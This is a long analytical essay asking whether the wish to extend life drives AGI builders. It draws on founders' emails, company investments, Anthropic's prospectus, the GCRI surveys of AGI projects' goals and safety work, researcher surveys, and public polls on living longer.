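In February 2015 Altman wrote on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His private email to Musk that May was consistent with this fear. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Musk was also worried about Google. In 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

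By 2017 the founders were arguing about who would control OpenAI. They wanted to turn it into a company that could raise billions. Musk asked for majority ownership and initial control, though he wrote that his control would quickly shrink. According to OpenAI, he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman. He warned Musk that the plan could give him absolute control over AGI, the same danger Musk feared from Hassabis. He then asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and asked how it connected to Altman's political goals.

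When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said it would be free of any need to make a financial return. Within two years, at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune. In a private 2017 note, made public in January 2026, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted such lines out of context, and elsewhere in the notes Brockman worried that taking the nonprofit away from Musk would be wrong.

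None of these passages mentions ageing, and disease plays no part in the quarrel. This is only weak evidence against the idea that life extension drove OpenAI's founders, because they were negotiating over shares and job titles rather than discussing why to build AGI. Both sides' lawyers also looked for passages that would hurt the other side. The papers are better evidence that control, money and fear of a rival mattered than that medicine didn't matter.

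### What they fund

Altman has put about $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman's Anti-Ageing Bet*. A social-media post quoted by NDTV describes this as his entire liquid wealth. In 2023, however, Altman told *MIT Technology Review* that he had divided his liquid wealth between Retro and Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and Helion received about twice as much as Retro. According to the same post, Retro has already raised $1 billion in its next funding and is worth $5 billion, but Newsbeast's *Επανάσταση στη μακροζωία* describes it as still preparing to raise the billion.

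RTR242, the first drug Retro has tested in people, is meant to help ageing cells clear damaged proteins. The company is testing its safety in Australia and has enlarged the trial from 76 to 108 healthy volunteers, Inc. Russia reports. Early data show no serious side effects. Retro hopes to treat patients with Alzheimer's disease next, but nobody yet knows whether the drug helps them.

Altman's $180 million investment in Retro is good evidence that he cares about ageing itself as well as single diseases, but weaker evidence about why he runs OpenAI. The two interests overlap, since Retro's scientists have used an OpenAI model to redesign proteins. But Retro doesn't need AGI to succeed, and someone who expected AGI to solve ageing within a few years would have less reason to put that much money into a conventional drug company. Altman may be hedging, or he may expect a profit.

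Google made a similar investment in 2013, when it founded Calico to study ageing, a few months before it bought DeepMind. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told *Time* that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, which is an argument for treating ageing instead. Calico has not yet brought a drug to market, and its drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in a trial in early 2025. Page hired biologists to do this work, so Calico shows that he wanted people to live longer, but not that he wanted AGI for that purpose.

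The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money than either. In March 2026, when its 26 percent stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, it promised to spend at least $1 billion within the year on health, jobs and safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the stake, but over a hundred times the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

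The foundation has started to give out some of the money. It opened a programme on Alzheimer's disease in April. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. On the same day, a cancer centre in North Carolina announced $40 million from the foundation to collect data for personalised cancer vaccines, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026). These grants fit what Altman has said about curing disease, but they are for particular illnesses and shared data, and ageing itself is left to Retro.

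In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI could speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia" (quoted in Turner 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). Amodei went further in a video for investors on November 10, promising an "age of miracles" and saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade.

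Drug company executives objected to Amodei's forecast. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, thought the outcome would be amazing but was unlikely, and that Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called such timelines "complete BS". Rami Elghandour, who runs a biotechnology company, called them insane things to say in a pitch for shares. Amodei didn't invent the forecast for the sale, since he had made much the same one in 2024. But he gave a stronger version when he had shares to sell, three months after admitting that most people find such talk deceptive.

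### Money and power as the real motives

Nine days after the video came out, Anthropic's shares began trading. The company raised $81.3 billion and ended the day worth about $1.8 trillion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing* reports that newspapers expected each of the seven founders to sell about $250 million in shares and keep far more. A promise to cure disease helps to earn such sums. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, thinks a drug company might pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make one arthritis drug 2 percent better. He adds that an AI company that helped cure a disease would win much more public trust.

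The founders kept control as well. The seven of them jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share pays them nothing, so its only value to them is the control it gives. An independent trust limits that control by choosing most of the board, but thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and recalled that Google had once promised not to be evil.

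Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and says he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Still, one of his motives seems to be to build powerful AI before less careful people do. Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, describes him as convinced that it might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building it before less responsible rivals do. Altman gave Musk almost the same reason in 2015, with Google as the rival.

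The founders' ages also make it less likely that a selfish wish to live longer is the main reason for haste. The mortality hazard in the table is the probability of dying in a given year, estimated roughly from US life tables.

| Person | Age | Chance that an average American man of that age dies within a year | Whose longer life he has said he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | about 40 | 0.4% | everyone's, as one benefit among several |
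| Altman | 41 | 0.4% | everyone's and his own |
| Amodei | 43 | 0.4% | everyone's |
| Hassabis | 50 | 0.6% | everyone's, by curing disease |
| Musk | 55 | 0.9% | nobody's, if it means a very long life |
| Goertzel | 59 | 1.2% | everyone's and his own |
| Kurzweil | 78 | 5% | everyone's, his own and his dead father's |
| Hinton | 78 | 5% | nobody's, if it means living forever |

If AGI would stop people dying, a one-year delay would give Amodei, who is 43, about a 1 in 250 chance of dying before it arrived, and probably less, since rich men live longer than average. He has put the chance that AI goes very badly at about 25 percent, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026). If the delay lowered that chance to 24 percent, it would help his prospects more than twice as much as it hurt them. Someone his age who cared only about his own survival should therefore be willing to wait a year for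 even a small gain in safety. Kurzweil, who is 78, would lose more by waiting, but he doesn't run a leading laboratory.

Money is a better reason to hurry, because a company that finishes a year late may lose its customers and investors to whoever finished first. Anthropic admits part of the problem in its prospectus, describing the pursuit of AI's public benefits as "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

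But the motive can also be to prevent other people's deaths. A year's delay poses little risk to Amodei himself, though tens of millions of other people would die during it. Some might be close to him, since a man of 43 may well have a parent of 75. Someone who has watched his father die shortly before a cure was found might care a great deal about that year, even if his own risk is small.

Money is also a poor explanation for why these careers began. Neural networks were unfashionable when Hinton took them up, and Amodei left physics for biology years before anyone could get rich from AI. Curiosity or grief may have brought people into the field, and competition may now set their pace. If so, their reasons for starting are weak evidence of why they won't slow down.

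### Religion and transhumanism

Some scholars study the traditions behind what the builders say. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In this pattern, the believer feels trapped in a world of decay and death, expects a perfect world to replace it soon, and hopes to live there in a purified body. In the AI version, the new body is a robot or a simulation. Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute and argued that popular books of this kind help win prestige and funding for the field.

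Kurzweil had rejected the comparison in 2005, writing that his view rested on understanding technological trends and required no faith. He is right that the resemblance doesn't make the forecasts false. A doctor with a new drug also promises relief from suffering, and only a trial can show whether it works. Geraci's account is more useful for explaining why the hope appeals to people and why they can keep it after a predicted date passes. But he drew it mainly from a few writers of popular books, and it may not fit Hassabis or Altman. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* applies the idea to Anthropic, treating the company's prospectus as the closest thing the industry has to a written creed. The article concludes that Anthropic's leaders seem like believers, which at least goes against the view that they only want money.

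The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, money and ideas, trace back to the eugenics of the early 20th century, and explain why companies are racing to build AGI. One link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres want engineers to build narrower systems with a defined purpose, which others can test properly.

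James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already criticised the TESCREAL idea in 2023, when Torres was developing it in essays. They called it a conspiracy theory and pointed out that many transhumanists are on the political left and want everybody to have new medical technology. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objected that the label groups together people who disagree about basic questions. They disagree especially widely about AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, comes from these circles and wants nobody to build it.

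The evidence supports part of Gebru and Torres's argument, that transhumanist ideas reached the people who now run the laboratories. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on the singularity, and Amodei first became interested in AI through a book by Kurzweil. But this evidence falls far short of showing that eugenics motivates them. Amodei says he took from the book the idea that computers would keep improving and set aside the rest.

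### How to weigh what they say

A stated motive is more believable if the person acted on it before they had anything to gain by claiming it. Kurzweil published a book on avoiding heart disease through diet in 1993, long before he was famous for predicting AGI. Amodei's move from physics to biology is similar evidence, because he was a student then and the move did not help him attract investors. His talk of an "age of miracles" is weaker evidence, because by then he had shares to sell.

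A statement or action is also better evidence of a person's motives if they stood to lose something by it. In Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton tells Bostrom that he could give the usual arguments for continuing his research, but that the truth is "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark made Hinton look reckless, so he had no obvious reason to say it unless he meant it. Altman's refundable deposit at Nectome cost him almost nothing, while the $180 million he put into Retro was a large part of his available money. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would be a real sacrifice, though according to Huxiu the promise is revocable. A founder who gave away 80 percent of $10 billion would still have $2 billion and the same share of the votes.

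People also sometimes act against the motives they state. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful AI for six months because of the danger. He registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. He may really have been afraid, but he evidently preferred to compete.

Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. It has a biology laboratory and has begun looking for drugs, as a company devoted to medicine would. But Khan considers coding its best-proven business, so Anthropic could be using that business to fund cures, or it could be promising cures to help sell shares. Both motives lead to the same actions as long as medicine is profitable. They would lead to different decisions if Anthropic found a treatment for a disease of the very poor, who could not pay, and had to decide whether to spend a few hundred million dollars on the trials.

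## Surveys of AGI projects and AI researchers

Eight famous people are too few to show why people across the field want AGI. The broadest evidence comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank that studies threats to civilisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), by GCRI's director, lists 45 AGI projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72 projects in 37 countries.

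For both surveys, Baum and his colleagues read websites, papers, interviews and press articles rather than questioning anyone themselves. They sorted projects by characteristics including institution, country, size, goals and safety work. In 2020 they counted a project as active if it had published any update in the previous three years.

The field grew much less than the rise from 45 to 72 projects suggests. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017, they found at least 70 projects active that year. Almost all of the rise came from better searching, especially of Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The totals also ignore project size, so DeepMind, with well over a hundred staff, counts the same as one person's hobby project.

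### What the projects said they wanted

The coders sorted each project's goals into one or more of six categories. They accepted only explicit statements by the project or its team, and gave the most weight to statements by its leaders. The table shows the results, with the 2017 projects recoded under the 2020 rules.

| Goal | Why the project wants AGI | 2017 survey (45 projects) | 2020 survey (72 projects) |
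|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by ending poverty or disease | 19 | 38 |
| Intellectual | as an achievement in itself, or to answer intellectual questions | 23 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 2 | 5 |
| Profit | to make money for its builders | 1 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | to benefit natural ecosystems | 3 | 3 |
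| Animal welfare | to benefit nonhuman animals | 2 | 3 |
| None identified | | 10 | 18 |

Humanitarian goals became more common than intellectual ones mainly because the second search found more companies. In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated a humanitarian goal, while 12 of the 15 academic projects stated an intellectual one. Humanitarian goals already led by 33 to 28 among the 70 projects now known to have been active in 2017.

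Life extension has no category of its own. The coders classed projects that aimed to cure disease as humanitarian. They might have classed a project to end ageing as humanitarian or transhumanist, depending on how its founders described it. They knew from earlier writing on AGI that builders might want it for their own benefit, but found no project with this as its stated goal.

GCRI's count of transhumanist projects is a poor measure of interest in life extension, because its definition covers benefits to robots as well as to people who want to overcome death. Of the five projects, only NDEYSS mentions immortality. It is a small GitHub project by a programmer who uses the name KarjamP, and its aims include copying human minds into machines so that people can achieve "digital immortality".

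The other four qualified for different reasons. Brain2Bot, a Nevada company, wanted to build machines with the emotions of a living being. AGI Laboratory had published work on how to treat sentient AI ethically, and its chief scientist had founded a transhumanist organisation. Ben Goertzel's SingularityNET promised to benefit both people and robots. Paul Rosenbloom, who led the Sigma project at the University of Southern California, had said in an interview that taking the ethical high ground might mean that AI eventually supersedes humans. His acceptance of that prospect suggests that he wasn't building AGI to live longer.

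Medicine is a more common goal, mentioned in eight of the 72 entries in the survey's appendix. GoodAI, a Czech company, wanted AGI that could find cures for diseases, and Kimera, in Oregon, mentioned cancer. Four of the eight are brain-research projects, whose medical goals mostly concern brain disorders. None of the eight mentions ageing.

About one in nine of the 72 projects gave a medical aim, and one gave immortality. The number of builders with such hopes could be higher, because people don't put every hope on a project's website. For example, Goertzel wants a very long life and led two of the projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET. The coders found no stated goal for OpenCog, and the entry for SingularityNET doesn't mention longevity.

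### Whether humanitarian projects were more careful

Fitzgerald and colleagues also coded how each project dealt with the dangers of AGI. They rated 18 projects as active, with dedicated safety efforts, and 12 as moderate, acknowledging the problem without working on it. Four projects dismissed the dangers, and the coders could not identify a position for the other 38.

Both surveys describe a link between projects' goals and their work on safety. Corporate projects that aimed to benefit humanity tended to be active on safety, and DeepMind and OpenAI are the best-known examples. Academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge tended not to work on safety. The 2020 survey also identifies a cluster of small companies with mixed goals and no safety work.

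The pattern makes sense because someone who wants AGI to help people has a reason to check that it won't harm them, whereas a scientist whose goal is to build it could consider the job done once it works. If the pattern were strong, researchers' stated goals would help identify who might neglect safety.

But the link between projects' goals and safety is weak. Of the 20 projects with only humanitarian goals, 11 were active or moderate on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 with only intellectual goals. Even if goals had nothing to do with safety, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time.

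The contrast between companies and universities is weaker still. Counting only the projects rated active, the codes in the appendix give these results:

| Active on safety | With a humanitarian goal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate projects | 9 of 26 | 1 of 19 |
| Academic projects | 2 of 6 | 3 of 9 |

Soar, a joint university and company project, appears in both rows. Overall, a third of the academic projects were active on safety, compared with 22 percent of the corporate ones, which is the opposite of what the clusters suggest. A humanitarian goal went with more safety work only among the corporate projects. Among the academic projects, the stated goal made no difference, although 15 projects are too few to rule out a difference.

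Even among companies, a humanitarian goal may not be what leads a project to work on safety. Of the 19 companies without such a goal, 12 had published no goal that the coders could identify. A company that writes little about itself will often publish neither a mission statement nor a safety policy, whatever its staff do in private. Size also matters, since three of the six largest projects were active on safety, but only four of the 30 or so smallest were. Unlike a lone programmer, a company with hundreds of employees can pay for a safety team and for someone to write an inspiring mission statement.

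Worry about safety could also be the cause of a project's humanitarian goal rather than its result. OpenAI's founders feared a dangerous AGI before they started the company, and that fear influenced both its mission and its early research.

The safety codes are also generous. The coders rated Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, as active on safety because it described its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. They gave Susaro the same rating because it promised unprecedented safety, although its leader had dismissed a whole class of doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. For companies like these, the survey may only be comparing marketing claims.

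Researchers could separate the effects of goals from those of institutions by following projects whose goals change while their size and owners stay the same. The two surveys include too few such cases. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only four real changes in stated goals and two in safety work between 2017 and 2020.

### Profit and private motives

Only three of the 45 corporate projects gave profit as a goal, but Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted the projects that sought profit. The coders ignored context, so a company that sold products did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. They listed the goal of Cognitive Science & Solutions as unspecified even though the company advertised that it had "no shortage of opportunities" to make money from its technology. The strict rule did keep the coders from guessing at motives, which mattered because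 three projects had explicitly rejected profit as a goal.

Public documents can leave out important evidence of a project's motives. For example, the coders classed OpenAI as purely humanitarian in 2020, when they could not have known of Greg Brockman's private note about making a billion dollars.

A project's goal also tells us little about why its staff work there. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified DeepMind's goal as humanitarian, although curiosity first drew its co-founder Demis Hassabis to AI. Its engineers might have joined for the salary, to work with clever colleagues, or because a parent had Alzheimer's disease. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviews as a next step.

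### How the field has changed since 2020

The 2020 survey left out most of the research that led to today's AI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was already so popular that deep-learning projects would have far outnumbered the others, so the coders included only deep-learning groups that said they were trying to build AGI. That was a reasonable way to keep the list manageable, but the leading AI companies now all use deep learning.

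Several of those companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not exist yet. The coders also looked for AGI projects at Amazon and found none, but Amazon set up an AGI team in 2023. Their top size category began at about 50 full-time staff, and OpenAI now employs thousands. A count that gave OpenAI and a hobbyist equal weight was already rough in 2020, and readers could learn very little from it today about the people most likely to build AGI.

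GCRI does not appear to have published a third survey, and no one else seems to have repeated the exercise, though others have updated parts of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety. In its *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), reviewers noted that OpenAI had committed to pausing development or deployment if its safeguards fell short, but found no public quantitative plan. They found no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for keeping AGI under control, though it had updated its safety framework that September. Both companies had received GCRI's top rating in 2020, so the rating depends heavily on how much a reviewer demands.

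There is no such update for goals, only separate statements by companies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it expects AGI to raise living standards worldwide, deepen human knowledge and make innovation easier, goals that GCRI would probably code as humanitarian and intellectual. The company also points out that never building AGI would prevent all harm from it, but rejects that option because it would mean giving up the benefits. A humanitarian goal can therefore be a reason both to work on safety and to build AGI despite the danger.

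### What researchers say when someone asks

*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) reports a survey of researchers' motives. Michael Cook, who builds software that designs games, emailed 114 researchers who had recently published papers on AI for games. Six emails failed to arrive, and he received 27 responses. He had also invited recipients to pass the survey on to their colleagues, so the response rate is uncertain, and he warns readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal.

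Cook first asked people to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper, so that his later questions would not suggest an answer. About half mentioned personal interest. He then asked them to rate several motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialisation the lowest, at 1.93. Cook acknowledges that some may have played down money because it sounds less noble, but none had mentioned commercialisation when answering the opening question.

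Cook also read the AI papers from a 2021 games conference and found that none mentioned the author's personal interest. The stated reasons were cutting costs, helping the games industry or giving AI new abilities. Anyone who coded these papers as GCRI coded AGI projects would have concluded that curiosity played no part in the field, when it was probably the main motive. Cook admits he did the same. In his first paper, he claimed without evidence that his software would ease the burden on game developers. As a newcomer, he thought it safest to give a reason that others already accepted.

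The games researchers' answers show that a motive can be common in a field and still be missing from all of its published work. The wish for a longer life could be another such motive. But games researchers are not AGI researchers, and few of them could expect their work to cure anything, so their answers don't show what motivates Anthropic's staff.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In the invitation, Gates asked how active researchers saw AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

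The early interviews included the question "What motivates you in your work (psychologically)?" Gates soon dropped it from the standard list, and only 22 of the 97 interviewees gave any answer. Nearly everyone said which benefits of AI excited them most, but people can be excited by a benefit that had no part in their choice of career. The *AI Risk Discussions website* contains 83 of the transcripts, which a researcher could search for remarks about ageing and death.

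Few of these interviewees had an urgent personal reason to want AGI. Their median age, estimated from when they graduated, was about 30. Of the 73 who thought AGI would come eventually, only about a third expected it within 50 years, so most of the others could hardly have counted on it to save their own lives. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and many interviewees would probably give earlier dates now.

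Severin Field used Gates's transcripts to write a questionnaire on why experts disagree about the danger from AI. He emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published conference papers, and received 111 responses (10 percent) (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is roughly the kind of AI that Dario Amodei expects to transform medicine.

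Respondents answered a question about when "we" should build AGI. Overall, 23 percent wanted more powerful and general systems as fast as possible, 28 percent wanted AGI soon but not at top speed, 42 percent chose "eventually, but not soon", and 7 percent said never. In industry, 36 percent wanted the fastest option, but only 18 respondents worked there.

Field found that people who wanted AGI soon were more likely to think that humans could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, while those who never wanted it mostly disagreed. This helps explain why some people were willing to hurry, but not what they hoped to gain. Someone who wanted AGI as fast as possible might have hoped to cure a sick child, make money or solve a mathematical problem.

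In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also surveyed researchers for a panel on the future of the field, and asked about AGI as a research goal. People can support this goal for different reasons. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which argues against the goal, mentions the wish for a single grand vision to unite the field, a motive missing from GCRI's categories. A researcher with that motive might be satisfied with AGI as a goal even if nobody reached it for a century.

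### The question nobody has asked

No published survey appears to have asked AGI researchers whether the hope of extending life motivates them. Existing studies show that few projects publicly state this motive, but they cannot show how common it is among the researchers themselves.

A fairly cheap survey could find out whether life extension motivates AGI researchers. Like Cook's, it should begin by asking people to explain in their own words why they work on AGI. It could then ask them to rate particular motives, listing curing diseases, slowing ageing for everyone, saving a relative and living longer themselves separately. A single question about "health" would mix very different motives, since GCRI classed curing disease as a humanitarian goal and would have classed a wish to live longer oneself as personal benefit.

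People can rate their motives in a survey, but they may not know which ones matter most. A survey could also ask when they would want AGI to arrive if doctors already had a safe pill that stopped ageing. If someone who would otherwise say 2030 says 2060, the wish for a longer life was probably most of their reason for hurrying. If they still say 2030, they are hurrying for some other reason. The researchers should ask a random half of the sample the question with the pill and the other half the question without it, because people who saw both might adjust their answers to look consistent.

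Some people may be embarrassed to admit that they want to live for centuries. Social scientists can use a list experiment to estimate how common such a motive is without anyone having to admit to it. A random half of the sample sees four ordinary motives and reports how many apply, without saying which. The other half sees the same four plus "I want to live much longer myself". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent of people hold the extra motive. The method needs a large sample. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, the margin of error would be almost 40 percentage points either way, compared with about 9 for 2,000 respondents.

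The survey should also ask people their age, whether their parents are alive, and whether they have paid for brain preservation. A 28-year-old employee who has paid for it gives better evidence of wanting a very long life than one who only ticks a box saying so.

The hardest part would be getting answers from the right people. Conference authors are easy to email, but the staff of a few companies matter more, and they may fear that an employer or a journalist will see their answers. A low response rate could also make the result unreliable. If 22 of Field's 111 respondents had said they wanted AGI in order to live longer, the share among all 1,090 people he emailed could have been from 2 to 92 percent, depending on how the others would have answered. People who care about longevity would be more likely than others to answer a survey about it, so the invitation should not mention the subject,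 just as Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety.

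## Polls of singularity enthusiasts and the public

Pollsters have asked transhumanists, readers of online AI forums, and the general public whether they hope to live longer, but nobody appears to have asked AGI researchers.

### Transhumanists

In the summer of 2012, the writer Hank Pellissier surveyed 818 self-described transhumanists and published the results with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank. He found respondents through social media and an online transhumanist magazine. Two people who shared the link had about 20,000 friends and followers combined. The editor of KurzweilAI, Ray Kurzweil's news site, declined to share it, partly because of doubts about the survey's methods.

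Pellissier asked people for their main reason for not wanting immortality, but oddly included "I do want it" among the answers. Of the 818 respondents, 76.2 percent chose that answer, while 8.1 percent cited boredom, 4.6 percent overpopulation, and 3.7 percent the hope of an afterlife.

Judging by the comments, the word "immortality" also put some people off. Many wanted to live as long as they liked and then be able to die, and some feared being trapped forever in a failing body. Pellissier had ticked immortality himself, but after reading the comments he decided that the option to end his life was closer to his view. The 76 percent figure may therefore understate how many transhumanists wanted a very long life, though it may also be too high because people who cared about the subject were more likely to click on the link.

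### Readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

Paying for cryonics is stronger evidence that someone wants to live longer than saying so in a poll. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, has often surveyed its readers about cryonics. In 2016, 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. They made up under 2 percent of the respondents but nearly 2 percent of everyone signed up worldwide.

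LessWrong's 2023 survey drew 558 people, three-quarters of whom found it on the forum. Of the 526 who answered the question on cryonics, 24 had signed up. Another 153 said they would like to but had not got around to it or could not do it where they lived, and 152 did not want it. Most of the rest were still considering it.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, answered a survey about brain preservation. Alexander posted the link for an organiser who favours the practice, and anyone could take part. Of 2,551 people, 45 had signed up for preservation and 1,140 did not intend to. When asked for the strongest reason against it, 32 percent chose the lack of evidence that the procedure preserves memory and identity, 24 percent the cost, and 15 percent the fear of waking up in a bad state. Some wrote that they did not want to live longer. But most objections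 were to the method, so the low sign-up rate is poor evidence that people are content with a normal lifespan.

Confidence that cryonics works does not explain well who signs up for it. *LessWrong and cryonics* reports that in the forum's 2012 survey, a sixth of the long-standing members and none of the newcomers had signed up, even though the long-standing members gave cryonics a lower chance of working. In 2023, the typical member who had signed up put the chance of revival at 17.5 percent, while the typical member who kept putting off the paperwork put it at 30 percent. Some people evidently want a longer life so much that they will pay for a chance they consider small.

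Astral Codex Ten readers typically gave themselves a 5 percent chance of reaching "eternal youth" through medicine before they died, and gave cryonics a 1 percent chance. Those who had signed up for cryonics gave themselves a higher average chance of eternal youth than the others did, 19 percent against 12, so hope in one method seems to go with hope in the other. This doesn't fit well with the organiser's suggestion that some people skip cryonics because they expect never to need it.

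None of this shows that these readers want AGI in order to live longer. No one appears to have polled enthusiasts directly on why they want AGI or the singularity. The nearest thing is a short LessWrong discussion, *Why do some people invest much of their energy trying to discover how to make AGI?* One commenter there said the reason they heard most often was to create a world without scarcity. Another suggested "necromancy", which resembles Kurzweil's hope of recreating his father. Two comments are too few to show how common these motives are.

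### The public and a life of 120 years

The best-conducted poll of the public is also one of the least favourable to life extension. In spring 2013 the Pew Research Center telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,012 American adults for *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) and asked about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those polled, 56 percent said they would not want the treatments themselves and 38 percent said they would. Among adults under 50, 42 percent would want them, compared with 34 percent of older adults.

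When the interviewers asked people how long they would ideally live, the median answer was 90, about 11 years above life expectancy at the time. Only 9 percent wanted to live past 100. Two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and the same share thought that longer lives would strain natural resources. 51 percent thought the treatments would be bad for society, and 41 percent thought they would be good.

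These were mostly first reactions, since 54 percent had never heard of the idea before the call. Respondents also thought other people were much keener on the treatments than they were, with 68 percent saying that most people would want them. Some may have wanted the treatments without admitting it, while others may have thought other people were greedier than they were.

Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, offered people immortality outright. They asked 911 American adults whether they would take a pill, developed by doctors, that let them live forever at their current age. Slashdot's *New Study* (2021) quotes the results from *The Independent*:

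| Age group | People | Would take the pill | Would not | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 593 | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| 60 to 84 | 272 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| 85 and over | 46 | 24% | 59% | 17% |

Barnett and Helphrey found no significant difference in willingness between the age groups. The oldest group's figure was lower, at 24 percent, but that was 11 people, and four more would have raised it to 33 percent. The sample was not representative. According to Lifespan.io's *Who Wants to Live Forever?*, the young people were psychology students and the older ones were healthy people living at home.

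In a survey of about 600 Australians a decade earlier, a similar share, 35 percent, said they would use a life-extending technology, but 65 percent supported the research. Many people apparently want scientists to develop a treatment they would not take, so support for longevity research is a poor measure of how many people want to live longer themselves.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2025 a blogger paid a polling company to ask Americans whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", assuming they could change their minds at any time. According to the blog post, *My hobby*, 66 percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. The post gives no sample size and leaves the company unnamed, as the company's terms require, so the exact figure is less trustworthy than Pew's. Even so, 66 percent is about twice the share who would take the pill.

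The blogger's question differs from the others in at least three ways. In its scenario, people are healthy, can opt out, and are youthful rather than fixed at their current age.

The promise of health is the best-supported influence on how long people say they want to live. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans in an online panel to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When people would keep a youthful mind or a youthful body, but not both, about 65 percent chose 85. When they would keep both, 80 percent chose 120 or more, and 42 percent of the whole sample chose to live indefinitely. This suggests that many people who turn down a longer life imagine spending the extra years in old age.

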